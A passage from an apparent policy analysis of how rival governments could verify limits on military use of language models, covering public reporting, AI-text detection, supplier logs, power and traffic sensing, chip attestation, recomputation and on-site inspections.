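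A contract dispute revealed more about the US government's use of language models than official publicity did. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected those restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised for classified work. After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. An internal Pentagon memo about the removal suggested that staff were using Claude in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*.

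Trump's order also resembled the start of a ban, and outsiders had trouble following what happened next. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the United States launched an air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of the order. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two people familiar with the military's use of AI confirmed this, but that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model. This was not necessarily a breach, because the order allowed continued use during a phase-out period. Still, it shows that a rival can learn little from a public order about what staff are doing at the time.

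The Chinese armed forces publish less, but some of their units advertise for suppliers. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters found about a dozen tenders issued that year by Chinese military bodies that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen model. Research is another source of evidence. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), from a Harvard study group, cites work at Xi'an Technological University in which DeepSeek's model generated military simulations.

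A tender is better evidence of purpose than electricity use because it describes the job. But it shows what a unit wanted rather than what it received, and a supplier may add a fashionable model's name to a product that barely uses it. A unit also does not need a tender to download a free model onto a computer it already owns. A university experiment is even weaker evidence of what military commanders use.

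All this evidence also dates from a time when advisory use was legal and officials were proud of it. Under a reciprocal limit, a ministry planning to cheat would stop issuing press releases about its use and would describe its servers as general office equipment in tenders. Today's tenders are therefore a poor guide to what outsiders would see if a ministry broke the limit.

### Looking for a model's style in official prose

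Researchers have developed a statistical method for detecting chatbot prose in large collections of text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

The researchers compare how often words occur in human writing from before ChatGPT and in text that a model produced. They then treat a new collection as a mixture of the two. If α is the share of text that a model wrote or altered, a word should appear with frequency

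(1 − α) × its human frequency + α × its model frequency.

The estimate is the value of α, the share of sentences written by a model, that best fits the words in the collection. Suppose a word appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 5 per cent of model sentences. If it appears in 1.6 per cent of the collection's sentences, then α is (1.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 15 per cent.

Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or altered about 18 per cent of the text in financial complaints, up to 24 per cent in company press releases and nearly 14 per cent in UN press releases. Growth had flattened by then, but they could not tell whether adoption had levelled off or newer models had become harder to recognise. The second possibility would matter a great deal to an inspector.

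The method can show adoption in an office that publishes a lot. In June 2026, for instance, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke approvingly of loading documents into a model and having it draft an annual report to Congress. Researchers could run the test on unclassified reports like that one and compare them with reports from earlier years.

Outsiders can't run the test on secret memos because they don't have the text. The public documents they have come largely from press offices and report writers, whose habits may differ from those of the planning staff. Even a leaked memo would be hard to judge. The word in the example would be missing from 67 per cent of 40-sentence pages written by a human and 13 per cent of those written by a model. Using hundreds of words makes the test more accurate, but an editor can change many of them in a few minutes.

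The method also looks only at wording, so it would miss the model's selection of facts in the reef memo.

### Suppliers' logs and public records

The company that runs an online model may hold the text of every request, which is the best evidence outsiders are likely to get of what a ministry used the model for. OpenAI publishes some of its findings on misuse of ChatGPT. In October 2025 it reported closing accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk.

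Drafting such a proposal is ordinary staff work, so these logs recorded advisory use almost directly. But OpenAI had to infer who was behind the accounts, and it could not see what officials did with the proposal. It also decides which cases to publish. The users it caught had turned to an American service that OpenAI does not offer in China, which someone trying to keep their use secret would be unlikely to choose.

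A state that agreed to a limit would probably avoid its rival's suppliers. Its own suppliers would be under pressure to protect it. Mishra and colleagues note that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked. An American company with a contract for a classified network might not see the government's requests to its model if the government keeps the logs on its own machines.

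When a ministry runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the supplier cannot see how the ministry uses it. At most, a download site has a record that someone downloaded a file that thousands of other people also downloaded, and the ministry can stay out of that record by getting the file from one of them.

In some countries citizens can request records from the government. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Stokel-Walker's *Revealed* (2025) reports that Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

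Kyle's chat history gave outsiders a rare look at a minister consulting a model, including both his questions and its answers. It could not show whether the answers influenced him, or confirm his department's statement that the tool did not replace advice from officials. Kyle's questions were harmless, but British law exempts material from disclosure if it would endanger national security, so a request for a nuclear planner's chat history would almost certainly fail, as it would in Beijing.

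### The false report of spring 2026

The close call during the war with Iran shows how advisory use can come to light when none of these sources has revealed it. War on the Rocks mentions it in one sentence, and many news outlets have covered it at length. Their accounts go back to a single CNN report published on 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), so the number of retellings adds nothing to the evidence that the story is true.

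The fuller retellings, such as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, agree on what CNN's sources said. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The military prepared to seize the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and realised it was wrong.

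The evidence consists of accounts from unnamed people. Four of them described the move to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source and is a guess about what China would have done. The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. In a reply quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, it said it does not comment on specific intelligence reports.

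If the account is right, officials came close to boarding a Chinese ship before they learned that a chatbot had identified its cargo. They were in the same military and had access to the report and its author, but the official format hid the chatbot's role, much as the house style hid the model's part in the reef memo. A foreign government would have seen ships and aircraft moving and had no way to connect them with a chatbot.

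The public learned of it months later, and only because insiders talked. Even then CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was really carrying. Compliance with a limit that allowed only tested models would depend on which chatbot was used.

The story also came out because the report was dramatically wrong. One of CNN's sources said that such errors were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, but the others have attracted much less attention. If, to use invented numbers, one in 1,000 model-assisted reports contained an error serious enough to set ships or aircraft moving, and one in ten of those errors reached a newspaper, the public would hear about one report in 10,000. It would hear even less about correct reports, although these would break a ban just as much as the false ones.

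### Why proof is hard to show

People can also suspect a model's influence where insiders say there was none. In the days after an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school, critics suspected AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

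Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had used old intelligence that did not show the school. When Military Times covered the case, officials had still not explained whether a person had checked the target. Insiders may have reasons to blame a person or a machine, and outsiders cannot see the drafts that would show which was at fault. A rival that relied on press reports could easily have recorded the strike as a case of bad AI advice.

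A spy could learn more, because an official in the planning office or an intruder in its computers might copy the requests and drafts and see exactly how a model shaped the advice. Spying is the only outside method that could regularly provide evidence of influence. But it depends on luck and years of preparation, and victims of such intrusions know that an intruder who can read a crisis file can also do more alarming things.

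A state that obtains such evidence has trouble using it. If it publishes a log, the other side can work out where the copy came from and then arrest the spy or close the gap in its network. If it describes the log only in general terms, allies and legislators have to take its word. In 1962 the United States could show the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba without exposing a human source. A log of chatbot requests, however, is only text, which a person or a chatbot could have made up, so the accused government would call it a forgery.

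A government can still act on secret evidence without publishing it. It might raise the matter privately, or quietly go back to using models itself. That would protect it from being exploited but would do little to impose wider penalties on its rival, such as a loss of reputation, that depend on others believing the accusation.

These difficulties are greater for China than for the United States. The detailed evidence about the United States comes from journalists with military sources, companies that argue in public, an elected legislature and officials who are willing to talk. For China, outsiders rely on tenders, academic papers and, occasionally, careless use of American chatbots. Suppose that a breach in Washington had a 30 per cent chance of being exposed and a breach in Beijing had a 5 per cent chance. In the first example of deterrence, a government has four times as much to lose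 as to gain, so it is deterred if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. With those stakes, the risk of exposure would deter Washington but not Beijing.

American opponents of a limit would say that it bound only the United States. China could answer that a leak after several months gives it little protection, that the most secret American offices leak least, and that American spying makes up for part of the difference in openness between the two governments. Neither government can measure how large that part is, because a spy service does not know what it has missed.

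## Can sensors and secure chips show what a government's computers are running?

Instruments could narrow that gap, because a current meter on a server works the same way in Beijing as in Washington and doesn't depend on leaks or a free press. Each government would have to let the other place sensors near its computers, or agree to use chips that can report what software they are running. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on what the governments could learn from the evidence. In the reef case, the rival might want to confirm any of five claims.

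| Claim | What it would mean in the reef case |
|---|---|
| Which chips exist, and where | The defence ministry has two servers with 16 AI chips in its basement |
| Whether they run AI | The servers were running a language model at four in the morning |
| Which model runs | It was the version that both sides had tested |
| What went in and came out | The 600 items went in, and a summary without the garbled radio call came out |
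| Who relied on the answer, and for what purpose | The leader chose the frigates because of that summary |

Verifying a rule that allows only tested models requires knowing which model is running. A disclosure rule, or a rule that a person must write one of the options, requires comparing the finished paper with the model's output. A ban on models in nuclear planning, or a rule that a human must decide, requires knowing who used the model's answer and for what. Compliance with any of these rules has to be shown for every computer the staff can use.

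### Designs for thousands of chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such monitoring might work between rival states. Each state would declare its large collections of AI chips and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check four things: that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large undeclared collection exists. They could use security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure quantities such as electric current, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Ideally, each of the six layers would cover all four checks, so that if one failed the others would still work.

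The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. If the low end is 2,000 chips for 90 days, the threshold is 180,000 chip-days of computing. An eight-chip server running for three hours on the night of the collision would use one chip-day. Baker and colleagues set the threshold high partly to keep inspectors away from ordinary computers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also focus on large projects. They consider how states could locate each other's AI chips, show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that a test result belongs to the right model. They assume strong political support for an agreement and a cheater with a state's resources. They say inference is hard to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model.

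Counting chips is the easiest part. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leaves. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if inspectors had access. A chip's replies to signals from servers in known places could also show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. That might show that the chip is near a capital city, but not which ministry it is in. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another device could reply in its place.

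Baker and colleagues propose tracing random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard. This works much better for large diversions than for small ones. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors trace 10,000 of them, chosen at random. If 10,000 chips are missing, the sample will include about 100 of them. If only 16 are missing, the sample has a 15 per cent chance of including any, and the owner could blame a clerical error if it did. Baker and colleagues suggest that users of small quantities might be exempt anyway, which would leave the whole basement in the reef case outside the system.

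### What the electricity shows

A sensor on the power supply can help show whether a known chip is running AI. The current a chip draws changes with its load, and training a model loads it differently from running one. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one. The model had 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek-V3.

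Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of the current drawn during permitted work only (idling, reading prompts and writing answers). The detector compared each new five-second stretch of current with the pattern in those recordings and flagged any stretch that differed too much. An inspector could therefore use it without examples of every possible violation. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways.

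For a more realistic trial, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among ordinary inference. The recording cut four short, and the detector caught the other 188 with a median delay of three seconds. However, 47 of those began while an alarm was already on, and Kimpson counted them as caught. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate of about six an hour, or 150 a day on a server that answers questions around the clock.

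The detector also depends on good reference recordings of permitted work, which show it what to expect. Kimpson used some of these recordings to fit the detector and others to set the level at which it raises an alarm. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm level included idling, but those used for fitting did not. Idling then looked so unusual that the alarm level rose far too high. The detector missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen no sign of the failure. In a separate exploratory test, training contaminated the reference recordings, and detection of one hidden run fell to zero, again without any warning.

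Inspectors can test for this by running some known training and checking whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of it, and the one with the badly assembled reference flagged 0.17 per cent. But with one of the contaminated references, the detector passed this test, flagging more than 99 per cent of the known training, and still missed the hidden run. Inspectors would therefore have to closely control how the reference is recorded, on a machine that the other government runs. They would also have to record it repeatedly, because a detector using a reference that Kimpson took from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

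Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, used labelled examples of training and other work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current a chip drew. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chips' built-in monitoring, across nine types of chip.

| Study | Main result | Lowest detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 per cent accuracy on families of models the classifier had not seen | 48 to 88 per cent, or at least 98 per cent with a second test |
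| Rahman and Tajdari | 98 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Kimpson, with a sound reference | All 188 scored bursts caught | At least 99.9 per cent of stretches |

The table makes Kimpson's detector look better than it should, because Kimpson did not test it against the disguise that the other two detectors handled worst. The disguises in Kimpson's experiment also did not adapt to the detector, as a determined government's might.

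All three studies look for hidden training, and none separates one purpose of inference from another. The closest they come is distinguishing reading from writing by electrical current. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference, the detector flagged all prompt reading. A sensor might therefore show that a ministry's server had read a lot and written little, but the pattern would probably be much the same whether it had summarised 600 reports or 600 invoices.

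Classifiers can get even this distinction wrong. Kimpson used the new recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classified every stretch of prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4 per cent of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A ministry that mostly feeds long documents into a model could therefore be wrongly accused of training one.

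Power sensing could be more useful under a rule that banned language models from a particular server. If the ministry had declared that the server only processed radar data, a language model running on it might stand out. Kimpson's detector stayed in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when a computer was busy with a kind of work that had not been declared, but nobody in these studies tried to hide a language model inside other work.

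### What the traffic shows

Data passing between computers also has a pattern. To fingerprint it, a monitor attaches a device to a cable and records the size, timing and direction of each packet, without needing to read the contents. Software then compares the record with patterns from known activities, or with the pattern the declared work should produce.

Large, conventional training is easy to tell apart from inference in this way. Groups of chips that train a model together regularly exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one full set of corrections at two bytes each would total about 1.3 terabytes, whereas the ministry in the earlier example sends and receives less than two gigabytes of text a day.

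Scher and Thiergart want to use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. Inspectors would let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with each other but limit the group's connection to the outside. The connection would be fast enough to carry text but too slow for the chips to join efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. This is a clever way to limit training, but it leaves inference alone, and inference is what the two sides of an agreement on advice want to limit. By most of the estimates given earlier, 128 chips could do more than ten times the ministry's ordinary work.

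Fingerprints can sometimes show more than that AI is running. *Whisper Leak*, described earlier, used encrypted traffic to infer whether a conversation was about a chosen subject. Of all the methods that don't involve reading the text, this comes closest to revealing purpose, but the subject is only a clue to it. An officer who asks about missile ranges may be planning a strike, checking a newspaper article or writing a training course.

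A tap that can read the contents would show much more. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine and approve the devices, which would log random samples of the data passing between chips or servers and check them against the declared work. With full access, such a tap could help identify the model, the request and the answer. The strongest version requires engineers to redesign hardware next to the chips, and it fails if the traffic is encrypted and the owner withholds the key. A tap further from the chips is easier to install but captures less. If the whole model runs inside one server, a tap on the building's network captures only the text going in and out.

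### How attestation works

Chips with the right security features can provide evidence about the software itself. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter what happens there. A simplified check would go like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures.
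2. When the server starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries an approved signature and refuses to load anything else. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. Before each further program starts, the system computes the program's fingerprint, the same kind of short number described earlier for model files. It stores the result where later software cannot change it. Engineers call this measuring the software. The program that runs the model can measure the model file in the same way.
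4. The inspector sends the server a new random number.
5. The chip signs the stored fingerprints and the random number together. The signed statement is the attestation.
6. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. The random number prevents the ministry from sending an old attestation again.

After a successful check, the inspector can send encrypted material that only the approved program can open. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The three organizations ran safety tests while keeping both the model and the test questions confidential.

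This confirms which model a machine is running. To confirm the model's inputs and outputs, the chip would also sign a certificate for each answer that links fingerprints of the request, the model and the reply. Baker and colleagues note that developers have released a limited version of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no major commercial supplier that offers such certificates and estimates that they need roughly five to ten years of research. Ansari expects the simpler attestation of a running model within two or three years, because cloud companies already rent out suitable hardware.

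Attestation could also fix a weakness in the rule that allows only tested models. As the reef memo showed, the same model gives different advice under different instructions. The two sides could build agreed instructions into the approved program, so that changing the instructions would change the program's fingerprint. The program could not control which documents the duty officer pasted in, but certificates could record the documents' fingerprints.

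All this depends on keeping the key secret. A state that obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce convincing attestations for software that never ran. The problem is acute between the United States and China, since each would have to trust chips that the other's companies designed or had access to. Baker and colleagues also describe the poor security record of such hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official certification, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security features from Intel and AMD. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after the chip leaves the factory.

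Baker and colleagues worry about the cost of replacing insecure chips, which they estimate at $120 billion for four million H100s. The small scale of AI advice helps here, for once, because 16 new chips at the same $30,000 each would cost the ministry only $480,000. Two governments could afford to design a special server together, let both sides' engineers take samples apart, and buy a few hundred. They could then have considerable confidence in what those servers ran.

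Another approach would not require trusting the chip. The computer would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model or the request. Researchers have demonstrated this for small models, but Ansari reports that producing the proof for the largest ones takes far too much time and computing to be practical.

### Repeating a sample of the answers

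Inspectors who distrust the ministry's chips can also check its records by running the model again. The ministry would log every request and answer, along with the model version and settings. At the end of each day it would give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, so that it could not later change an entry without being detected. The inspectors would choose a random sample of requests only after receiving the fingerprint. They would then repeat those requests on a separate machine running the declared model and compare the answers.

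Two runs of the same model do not always match exactly, even when nobody is cheating. Computers round numbers, and small differences in the order of the calculations can lead to a different word. Inspectors would therefore need a test that allows for small mismatches. For instance, they could feed the logged answer back into the declared model and calculate how likely the model was to choose each word. An answer from another model should contain more words to which the declared model gave a low probability. Allowing mismatches leaves some room for cheating, and Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake records that pass a simple rerun, so inspectors would need additional checks.

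The size of the sample depends on what the inspectors want to catch. If a share f of the logged answers came from another model, and each repeat gives a clear result, the chance that n repeats include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of requests went to another model, repeating a random sample of 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. But the ministry makes 200,000 requests a day, and if only one went to another model, a sample of 300 would have only a 0.15 per cent chance of including it. The ministry's daily work needs only about one to ten chips, so repeating all of it on a similar machine would be inexpensive.

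Secrecy is a bigger difficulty, because the log contains intercepted calls and embassy cables. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines so that it could trust the result, and the inspected side would control the doors and cables so that only the verdict could leave. Such an arrangement is easier to imagine for a company's training data than for papers from a leader's crisis meeting.

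Recomputation confirms only the entries in the log. To check whether the log is complete, inspectors could compare it with readings from a power meter. Repeating the logged work would show how much computing it should have required, and the readings would give an estimate of how much the server actually did. If that estimate were accurate to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), as many as 10,000 of the day's 200,000 requests could be missing from the log without the totals looking wrong. The staff in the reef case needed at most a few dozen requests, too few for this comparison to detect.

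### Letting a program read the log

Verifying a ban on using models in nuclear planning requires evidence of what the models are used for. A fingerprint of the model cannot provide that evidence, but the text of the requests might. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, discuss agreed programs, or even an AI system that both sides trust, that could examine secret material inside protected hardware and release only a result. Such a program could read every request in the ministry's log and report whether any concerned the use of nuclear weapons, without showing the text to foreign officials.

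It would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, the ministry's 200,000 daily requests would produce 200 false alarms, and someone would have to read the secret text to resolve them. It would also miss conventional staff work that was later used in a nuclear briefing, like the reef summary.

Even a correct answer could be dangerous to release. An immediate report that the ministry had asked nuclear questions would reveal what it was considering, as would the hourly request counts discussed earlier. A delayed report would arrive too late to affect the crisis.

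The text also doesn't show who relied on an answer. With secure logins and signed certificates, inspectors might establish which documents the duty officer's account sent to which model, and what summary it received. They would not know whether the analyst believed the summary, whether the planner had already made up his mind, or whether the leader read the whole summary. None of the technical mechanisms can show these things, though interviews or sealed records of the deliberations might give a better indication.

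### Controls that work on companies

Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models after training, and rates 15 of them "currently deployable", meaning that a major supplier already runs the underlying technology. They include counting the tokens in each request, identifying the customer, filtering answers and cutting off an account. The rating does not cover whether a mechanism would survive an attack.

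Ansari therefore rates every mechanism again, against opponents of low, medium and high capability in four roles: the developer of the model, the organisation that deploys it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an unsophisticated user, but against a deployer with the resources of a state, three are partly effective and the other 17 are inadequate. The company that provides the model operates most of the controls, so they no longer apply when a state runs its own copy.

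The three partial successes are attestation from a trusted execution environment, limits on how many requests a customer can make, and cryptographic signatures that a supplier adds to a model's reasoning and its use of other software. Fewer of these would probably succeed with a ministry. Ansari considers request limits partly effective because even a state must use commercial platforms to reach commercial scale, but a defence ministry advising one leader doesn't need that scale. Ansari also notes that suppliers' signatures stop being effective when a model runs on the user's own machine. That leaves attestation, which helps only if the ministry uses a machine that can provide it.

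These ratings are the judgement of one researcher, Ansari. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. But someone would have to disagree very strongly with Ansari's 17 ratings of inadequate to conclude that the mechanisms could form a reliable system.

Ansari is more hopeful about what governments could do together. The paper also rates how well each mechanism would suit an agreement between states, and puts five at the centre of such an agreement: attestation, suppliers' signatures, reports on tests of a model's abilities, tracking which region handles a request, and keeping inference within agreed territory. Governments could jointly set up an authority to check signatures and test reports, which no single government can do in a way its rival will trust. Tracking requests across borders is also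 easier if the countries on both sides cooperate.

Ansari makes clear that a mechanism's suitability for a treaty is separate from its resistance to cheating. Three of the five central mechanisms (test reports, regional tracking and territorial limits) are among the 17 that are inadequate when the deployer is a state. A state could submit an honest report on one model and use another. Ansari's scheme would work best where two governments both want to supervise private companies, but under a limit on AI advice, each government would be the party under suspicion.

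### A few undeclared machines

All of these devices monitor machines that inspectors know about. Suppose they caught 99 per cent of violations on declared servers but only 3 per cent of those on undeclared ones. A government that planned to cheat would use an undeclared server, so its chance of being caught would be 3 per cent. Better sensors in the declared data centre would not raise that chance. In the earlier example of deterrence, even a government with four times as much to lose as to gain would cheat unless the chance of detection exceeded 20 per cent.

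Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could hide within the error margins of sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews are also unlikely to be reliable, because so few people would need to know. OpenAI credited 287 of its staff and other contributors with work on GPT-4, any of whom might have talked, whereas a planning office could keep a hidden model running with one technician and the officers who used it. Baker and colleagues think that only security features inside the chips and taps on their connections might work at this scale. Both have to be in place on the machine used to break the rule.

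One way around this is to control the model instead of the machine. If a company encrypts a model so that it runs only on approved chips, and closely guards the data centres that hold it, inspectors may be able to account for every copy. Scher and Thiergart think this is a promising way to monitor inference. It can't work for existing open-weight models, because people have already copied them on to an unknown number of disks. A government might also evade the controls by ordering one of its own companies to hand over a model.

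Guarding the best models could still help, because a government would gain less from a hidden office that had to use an older or smaller model. A lower chance of detection could then be enough to deter cheating, though probably not one as low as 3 per cent. However, a small model may be good enough to summarise reports.

Chip makers could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission, so an undeclared server would soon become useless. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever grants the permission could switch off a rival's computers, a power that no defence ministry is likely to accept. They suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can disable a chip, or letting each state license its own chips while the other side watches. Neither version would affect the millions of chips already in use, or an ordinary desktop computer.

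Such tools are more useful for confirming that something happened than that it didn't. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could skip some checks if they only had to verify a positive claim about how a state used its chips. With an attested server, a government could prove that the tested model wrote a particular summary, and nobody would have to search the building for laptops. Proving that no model wrote it is much harder, because a page that an officer composed alone and one that an officer retyped from a hidden screen would both lack a certificate.

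## Could inspectors or sealed records confirm how advice was produced?

An inspector who enters a room may notice a hidden screen. American and Soviet teams spent years visiting each other's missile bases under rules that could partly apply to an office. A ministry could also seal a record of each draft as its staff write it, then open a few of them later to show how a memo was produced.

### A day in the operations directorate

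Suppose the two rivals in the reef case have banned language models from nuclear planning and agreed that, for other crisis papers, an officer must write at least one option before a model proposes any. One side now inspects the other's 400-room operations directorate, the part of the general staff that plans and runs military operations. The visit follows the INF Treaty's rules for short-notice inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a team had at most ten inspectors, reached the site within nine hours and stayed no longer than 24 hours. The escorts use managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

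The host first declares which servers run which AI models, which offices can reach them, and for what work. Any unlisted server is then a breach, whatever it was doing, although the list alone proves nothing. The rival also learns from the list which offices depend on AI and which machines to attack first. The host could replace room numbers and network addresses with codes, and decode only the entries that inspectors ask to check.

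The inspectors then choose rooms at random, because the host would pick clean ones. Inspectors who enter a room can confirm what equipment is there at that moment, but they also see maps, papers and faces. Escorts could clear the desks and cover the maps. The 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy equipment, offers a precedent. Under its rules, reproduced in *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors could look inside certain armoured vehicles to check that the vehicles could not carry an infantry squad, while the host shrouded sensitive equipment inside.

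The same treaty gave offices much stronger protection. Its inspectors could enter places that regularly held the listed equipment, but escorts could keep them out of other areas reachable only through doors up to two metres wide, according to the text in Britain's *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*. The host could also declare something a "sensitive point" and delay access to it, under a definition in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*. The door rule did little to weaken the treaty because a tank can't fit through a two-metre door. It would be a bigger problem for checking AI advice, since a laptop can fit through such a door and almost every room in an operations directorate is behind one.

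In each room, the team runs an inventory program that computes fingerprints of all the software installed on the computers, compares them with an agreed list and searches for model files. This confirms what was on those disks during the visit. A complete list of a general staff's software would help a hacker find its weaknesses, so the two sides might allow the program to report only whether each machine matches the agreed list. The host could still keep a model on an encrypted part of a disk, where it would look like any other encrypted data, or use one on a computer outside the building.

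The team next asks for the logs of the declared models. Inspectors pick a few hours, and the escorts show them the entries on a screen with the sensitive parts blacked out. The inspectors can see which model answered and when, and whether an officer's option is timestamped earlier than the model's, although the host controls the clock that sets these times. With intercepted calls and embassy cables hidden, an inspector may not be able to tell whether a request was about a nuclear strike or a collision.

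Interviews could reveal things that computers don't store, such as who read the model's summary and who believed it. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of safety for the staff. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect secrets. The question "Did you see a model's answer before you wrote this option?" is narrow enough, but an officer who had broken the rule would probably lie. Baker and colleagues note that lie detection is not reliable enough to help. An honest officer might also give a wrong answer after using a summary without knowing that a model wrote it. Interviews would also show the rival's spies who the planning officers are. Screens and code numbers could hide the officers' faces and names, but would make it harder to check that the right people had come.

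An officer might also report a violation unprompted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies partly on whistleblowers because states may be unable to gather intelligence inside military facilities. It argues that people working on a secret superintelligence project may fear the result. An officer who sees a colleague summarise cables with a chatbot has less to fear, and so is much less likely to risk prison by reporting it.

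The visit ends with an exercise in which the staff handle an invented crisis while the inspectors watch, which can show whether the staff are able to work as the rule requires. In the reef case, the staff had three hours to read 600 items of 200 words each, or 120,000 words in total. One officer reading 250 words a minute would need eight hours, so at least three officers would have had to share the reading and do nothing else. If only one was on duty, inspectors could be fairly sure that nobody had read all the original reports before writing an option.

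A good performance is weaker evidence, because staff who can follow the rule under observation may ignore it when no one is watching. The rival also learns from the exercise how fast the staff reach a decision and where they get stuck. Using invented documents would protect the real intelligence but still reveal the pace of work. The host could deliberately slow down, but inspectors would then learn less about how the staff cope with a real crisis.

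### One workstation in 400 rooms

Suppose one of the 400 rooms contains an undeclared workstation with a model on it, and the team inspects 20 rooms at random. The chance that it enters the right room is 20/400, or 5 per cent. Over four visits, with a fresh draw each time, the chance of entering it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent.

This assumes that the inspectors recognise the workstation and that it stays in the building. The table shows how the result changes with the number of visits, the inspectors' skill and the size of the violation.

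| Inspections of 20 rooms each | Chance of finding at least one workstation |
|---|---|
| One visit | 5 per cent |
| Four visits | 19 per cent |
| Four visits, if inspectors recognise the machine half the time | 10 per cent |
| Twenty visits | 64 per cent |
| Four visits, if ten rooms have such a machine | 87 per cent |

The INF Treaty at first allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, but those had to cover all the other side's missile sites. A state with a similar quota would be unlikely to use it all on one office building. Four visits would give just under the 20 per cent chance of detection needed to deter a government that has four times as much to lose as to gain. Inspectors could reach exactly 20 per cent by never entering the same room twice, but the staff could then safely move the workstation into a room already checked.

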